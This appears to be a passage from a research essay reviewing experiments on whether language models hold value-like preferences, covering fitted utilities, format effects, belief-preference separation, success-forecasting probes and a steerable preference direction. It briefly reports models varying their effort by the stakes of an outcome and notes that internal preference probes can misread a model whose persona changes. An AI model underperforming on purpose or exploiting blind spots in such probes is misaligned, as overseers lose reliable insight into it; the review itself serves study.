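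One of their experiments directly tests whether these utilities behave like a value function. They wrote 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two end states. Suppose working hard leads to a promotion 70% of the time, coasting leads to one 20% of the time, and a model gives the utilities in the second column.

| State | Stated utility | Value with realistic odds | Value with the odds swapped |
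|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No promotion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Working hard | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Coasting | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The last two columns assume a reward of 1 for promotion and no other rewards. In the experiment, the researchers found the best-fitting rewards for the two end states and measured the remaining error. The error fell substantially as models became more capable. When they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the error stayed high.

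Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models value some states as means to an end. Their experiment shows that the models' utilities for the starting states tend to follow the utilities of what those states usually lead to. But a model that valued hard work for its own sake at 0.7, and coasting at 0.2, would have the same four utilities. The swapped odds would fit that model just as badly, so the control doesn't rule it out. These values would have to match the odds in process after process, which seems like a coincidence, but people's writing may explain it. People praise hard work partly because it tends to bring good results, and a model could learn to value hard work from that praise without learning the reason for it.

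The devaluation experiments on rats suggest a stronger test, in which an experimenter tells the model that managers at this firm promote whoever works least, checks that it accepts this, and asks again. If its utility for hard work drops, the model valued hard work as a means. The improvement with scale is also ambiguous, since more capable models know more about what leads to what. A model that only predicts what a sensible person would say should improve in the same way.

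### How stable are stated preferences?

The study required the models to answer "A" or "B". *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated part of it with and without a neutral option, using the same countries whose citizens' lives the models had appeared to value differently. A ranking of countries appeared only when the neutral option was left out. The paper concludes that such answers are largely constructed in response to the format of the question.

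Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, typing errors, different option labels and several phrasings of the question. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". They treated this as a way of expressing indifference and averaged over both orders, which made the utilities fit better. Averaging addresses the effect of order, but a nearly indifferent model can still appear to have a preference if the question has no option for indifference.

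The wording also mixes beliefs with preferences. The question is which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, so its answer can depend on what it infers from an option. For example, news that doctors saved ten people from a disease in some country might suggest that the disease is common there.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without seeing what was at stake.

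| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models were not already doing their best. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but the third figure suggests that a stated outcome can affect their work, at least if it resembles something developers trained them to avoid. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, but naming an option resembles the original survey much more than working for that option does.

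### Asking for beliefs separately

A choice reflects both beliefs and preferences. To separate them, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, whether to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers then fitted the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

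Leaving deferral aside, a model that diagnoses illness whenever it puts the probability of illness above 1/11 acts as if a missed illness were ten times as bad as a false alarm. But if it reports 1/11 when it believes 1/5, the ratio is only four, so the inferred preference depends on the accuracy of the reported belief. Random errors in the reports made little difference to the inferred preferences, though a consistent bias could still distort them.

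The fitted costs and reported beliefs together matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. The models' descriptions of their own costs matched only 24% to 60%. So the models' choices were a better guide to their priorities than their own descriptions.

The researchers also put the true probability into the prompt, which should change only the models' beliefs. The matches rose to between 90% and 99%, but the fitted costs also changed, as if deferring now had a higher cost. Predictions correlated with the actual improvement at −0.26 when they held the old costs fixed and at 0.75 when they also used the new costs. Either the information changed what the models were trading off, or their earlier decisions had not used the probabilities they reported. In both cases, the costs fitted to one prompt describe the models' behaviour under that prompt and may not apply to others.

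### Forecasts of success inside the network

A language model can contain value-like signals even if nobody trained a critic. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses linear probes on a model's activations, taken before it writes anything, to predict how often it will solve a given maths or coding problem. These predictions are useful for sending each problem to the model most likely to solve it. The signal is plainly knowledge and doesn't show whether the model wants to solve the problem, just as a student's expectation of failing an exam doesn't show whether the student wants to pass.

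Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used temporal-difference learning to train a small network to predict from a language model's activations whether the model's answer would be correct. The predictions remained accurate when they kept under 1% of the activations, from what they call value neurons. Other neurons, which they call dopamine neurons, track whether the latest paragraph has raised or lowered the chance of success.

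Setting 1% of the activations to zero in one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters reduced its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged across the four layers tested. Setting random activations to zero instead left accuracy at 74.6%. Factual recall hardly changed in the one layer where it was also tested.

A lower score after the signal is deleted might suggest that the model has lost the goal of being right, but damage to its ability to reason would lower the score too. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen activations may overlap with unusually large ones that matter for other reasons. Raising the signal would be more informative than deleting it. If the signal is a forecast of success, raising it should make the model overconfident and stop it checking its work, whereas if the signal reflects how much the model values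 success, the model should check more. Another test would be to tell a model to fail on purpose. The model would still need to know which answers are correct, so a signal that kept tracking correctness while the model aimed for errors would be knowledge rather than a goal.

Attempts to steer models with such signals have had mixed results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) pushed the activations of Qwen2-7B along a direction that predicts correctness. Moving from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one raised accuracy by 9.1 percentage points on questions that invite common misconceptions, while a random direction had no significant effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) could also predict correctness before the answer, in models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, but in small tests none of its directions consistently improved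 success on new questions. The accuracy gain in Qwen2-7B could mean that the push strengthened the model's goal of being truthful or that it improved the model's access to its knowledge.

### A direction that controls choices

The best evidence of an internal preference comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose which one to carry out. They then fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from activations. On new tasks, predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

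The researchers added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the sign. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

Two results count against the idea that this direction is another forecast of success, which it would be if the model just preferred tasks it expected to do well. When a prompt told the model that it adored cheese, tasks about cheese scored higher, although the prompt hardly made the model better at them. Harmful tasks scored below harmless ones for the default assistant, but the order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil character. A probe trained on a separate network's representation of the same text did not show this reversal, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain it.

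The direction therefore seems to carry an evaluation, but like a Q-value, it combines the value of an action with the value of what follows from it. A high score for writing a poem doesn't show whether the model likes poems or likes what they lead to, such as a satisfied user. The direction also isn't a separate goal component, which could be changed without affecting the model's predictions about the world. The same direction separates true statements from false ones, so pushing along it might change what the model treats as true.

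It isn't clear whose preference the direction represents either. The probe trained on the assistant correlated at 0.24 with the evil character's utilities, even though the two characters' utilities were slightly negatively correlated (−0.15). The characters apparently share some of the machinery for evaluating tasks but disagree about what is good. In Qwen, steering had no comparable effect, and a probe trained on the default assistant predicted almost nothing about a version that further training had made sadistic. Someone who calibrated such a probe on a well-behaved assistant could badly misread the same network after its character changed.
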